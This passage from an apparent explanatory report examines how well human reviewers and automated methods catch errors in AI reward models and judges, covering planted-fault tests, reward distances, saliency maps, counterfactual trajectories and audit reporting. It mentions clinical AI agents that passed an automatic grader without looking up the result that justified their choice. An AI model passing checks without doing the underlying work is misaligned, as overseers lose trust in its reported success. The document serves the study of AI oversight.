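| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

These results give a rough psychometric function for checking a judge. The teachers reached the sensitivity that defines a just-noticeable difference (JND) when the error was between two and three points, more than half of the 1-to-5 scale. These figures are approximate because there were few errors. The correct scores are also open to doubt because one researcher set them after reading the judge's comments, although other ways of setting them gave almost the same overall result.

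The teachers also didn't always act on the errors they caught. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the judge was right. An auditor who looked only at the revised scores would miss most of what the teachers had noticed.

Planted errors can measure reviewers' sensitivity only if the reviewers also see correct items. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models rejected over 99% of the faulty recommendations. But as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully someone had checked them, one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Tested only on faulty items, that model would have looked like an almost perfect auditor. Human audits need correct items for the same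 reason, but the catch rate doesn't carry over to people, because the reviewers were language models and the evidence against each faulty recommendation was always in view.

People may also find it harder to catch the mistakes that remain after an automatic check becomes stricter. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 untrained people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched the different-person pairs. People's sensitivity was 1.81 for mistakes made at a lenient setting and 1.24 for mistakes that remained at a much stricter one. The share of wrong matches they accepted rose from 8.5% to 21%.

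Programs with similar accuracy also left mistakes that differed in how hard they were for people to catch. At the strictest setting, sensitivity ranged from 1.06 for one program to 1.44 for another. Each program contributed only three pairs per setting, so a few unusual faces may explain part of this range. Even so, a reviewer who catches a poor reward model's errors may not catch a good one's.

### Rare faults

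Planting errors is especially useful when real ones are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions? (2026)* examined AI agents that look up laboratory results and order treatment. Among 587 runs that the standard automatic grader had accepted, a step-by-step checker flagged nine, or 1.5%. In all nine, the agent was right to order nothing but had never looked up the result that would justify this.

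Suppose 1.5% of an agent's clips contain a fault, and reviewers perform like the teachers, catching 44% of faults and wrongly flagging 10% of clips without one. They would find about one fault and raise 15 false alarms for every 150 clips. If they watched 300 clips and found nothing, the auditor could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.3% of clips are faulty. With perfect reviewers, the limit would be 1%. Laboratory search experiments suggest that people may also miss more faults when faults are rare, which would raise the limit further.

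Fifty planted faults and 50 clean clips are enough to estimate roughly how often a reviewer catches faults and how often they wrongly flag clean clips. Such a test can also reveal that a reviewer misses one type of fault. A clinical grader detected 91% of planted faults overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had removed a laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted faults and a majority vote of language models caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. This is about the rate expected if their misses were independent, and it is a good reason to combine different kinds of reviewer.

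Auditors can't use planted faults to estimate how common real ones are, and planted faults may be easier to find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence (2026)*, an automated judge of clinical notes scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed but 0.827 on errors physicians selected. The paper also cites a study in which physicians who couldn't see the source document caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions. A missing action in a robot clip, such as a check for obstacles, could be similarly hard to notice.

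*Eval-Pair Matrix (2026)* warns that an apparent false alarm on a clean clip may be a real error that nobody planted. If half of a reviewer's 10% false alarms were real errors, the true rate would be about 5%, and at a 44% catch rate, d′ would be 1.5 instead of 1.1. An auditor should therefore recheck every clean clip that a reviewer flags.

### Checks that do not depend on eyesight

A computer can compare two reward functions directly. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, a survey, describes the best-known method, EPIC. It first removes differences that can't affect which behaviour is best, such as bonus points for approaching a goal that the agent loses again on moving away. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is

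√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance between identical rewards is 0, and the distance between unrelated rewards is about 0.7. A small distance guarantees that agents trained ideally on the two rewards will perform similarly. Later distance measures account for how the environment responds to actions, and the family in *STARC (2023)* also guarantees a minimum difference in performance.

This calculation could reveal an error of any size, whether or not people can see it, but the result depends on which behaviour the sample contains. For the model that ignores foot clearance, suppose that speed, jolts and clearance contribute independently to the true reward across the sampled steps, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 points. The correlation between the model and the true reward is then 0.95, and the distance is 0.15. If the sample includes shuffling and high-stepping gaits, so that the standard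 deviation for clearance is 6 points, the distance is 0.52. A narrow choice of clips that misleads human viewers would therefore also mislead this calculation.

A large distance from a reference reward doesn't prove that a reward is bad, since very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design (2026)* measured this distance for automatically revised rewards. It barely correlated with the trained agents' performance (−0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated robots), though the correlation reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

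A bigger obstacle is the lack of a true reward to compare with. An auditor can still measure the distance between two learned reward models and look for the behaviour on which the two rewards differ most, but people then have to decide which model is right.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, instead looked inside reward models by mapping how much each part of an image affects their output. In a simple game, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block, which it covered on arrival. The map led them to suspect that the reward model's output depended on whether the block was still visible, so they tested it on edited images. When they deleted the goal, the model gave about 1 point although the agent had not reached it, and when they added a second goal, the model gave about 0 to an agent that had reached the first.

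No viewer of ordinary clips would have found this fault, because the model judged all of those clips correctly. But the fault didn't always matter, since agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even in a version of the game with two goals. The method finds differences that a model responds to, but people still have to guess what the map means, make the edited images and work out whether the fault could do harm.

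Similar tests exist for text. *RewardExplainer (2026)* instructs a language model to remove only one named feature from a response, so that an auditor can see what that feature contributes to the score. *Reward Auditor* tests whether realistic changes to the input systematically weaken a reward model's confidence in its preferences, and reports the effect's size and significance.

An auditor can also compare what an agent did with what it might have done. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) search for a second trajectory that starts from the same state, differs little from the first and gets a clearly different reward. For example, a car might get 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, which suggests that the model penalises swerving. For the walking robot, such a search could find two gaits that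 look alike to viewers but get very different scores.

Wehner and colleagues tested the idea on a small neural network instead of people. They trained it on 800 such pairs from a simulated rescue game, then had it predict the reward of new trajectories. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The network also received 46 ready-made measurements of each trajectory, such as the time spent using an item, which a person watching a video would have to judge by eye. It is unknown whether the explanations help people. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration (2021)* noted that there was no comprehensive way even to measure how well someone understands a reward function.

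Luo and colleagues offer a narrower check that also works as a repair. They redrew each video so that every object not mentioned in the instruction was back in its original place, then scored it again. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The check works when the fault involves moving the wrong object, but it wouldn't detect a robot that opens the right drawer too roughly.

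| Check | What people still have to do |
|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | Supply a reference reward, or judge where two models disagree |
| Maps and edited inputs | Guess what the model responds to and decide whether it matters |
| Counterfactual trajectories | Decide whether the difference in reward is justified |
| Redrawn videos | Recognise the type of fault and specify what should stay in place |

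All of these can draw people's attention to a small difference. Once they have noticed it, whether the robot should get 5 points for lifting its feet higher is a question of values rather than perception. People may still answer it badly, but showing them the behaviour on a larger screen won't improve their answers.

### Stating an audit's resolution

A microscope comes with a statement of the smallest detail it can resolve, and an audit report should have something similar. At a minimum, it should list the features the auditor tested, the smallest difference the audit could detect in each, how many people took part, how many judgments they made, and any behaviour that nobody tested. Here is an invented example for the walking robot.

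| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clips | Two seconds, side view, walking at 0.8 to 1.5 m/s on a flat floor |
| Judges | 84 people without robotics training, one answer each per pair, sides randomised, no "tie" button |
| Detection standard | 80% power in a one-sided 5% test for each pair |
| Speed | 0.075 m/s, worth 1.5 points |
| Jolts | One jolt, worth 1 point |
| Foot clearance | 0.75 cm, worth 3 points |
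| Known-answer pairs | 96% correct when speeds differed by 0.5 m/s |
| Planted faults | 22 of 50 caught, with false alarms on 5 of 50 clean clips |
| Not tested | Body lean, running, carpets, combinations of faults, behaviour after further training |

The auditor should report each difference in both physical units and points, because the points depend on the assumed reward function. If clearance is worth 8 points per centimetre rather than the assumed 4, an unnoticed difference of 0.75 centimetres is worth 6 points instead of 3.

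Where possible, the auditor should measure the thresholds using the audit's own judges and clips. An auditor who borrows them from dot experiments or another robot should say so in the report. The auditor should also report known sources of shared error, such as a single camera angle, because adding judges does not reduce these errors.

The last row needs updating whenever the agent changes. If further training lowers the robot's feet by three centimetres, or makes it walk at 2 metres per second, the agent's behaviour is outside the range the audit covered, and the old agreement figure no longer applies.
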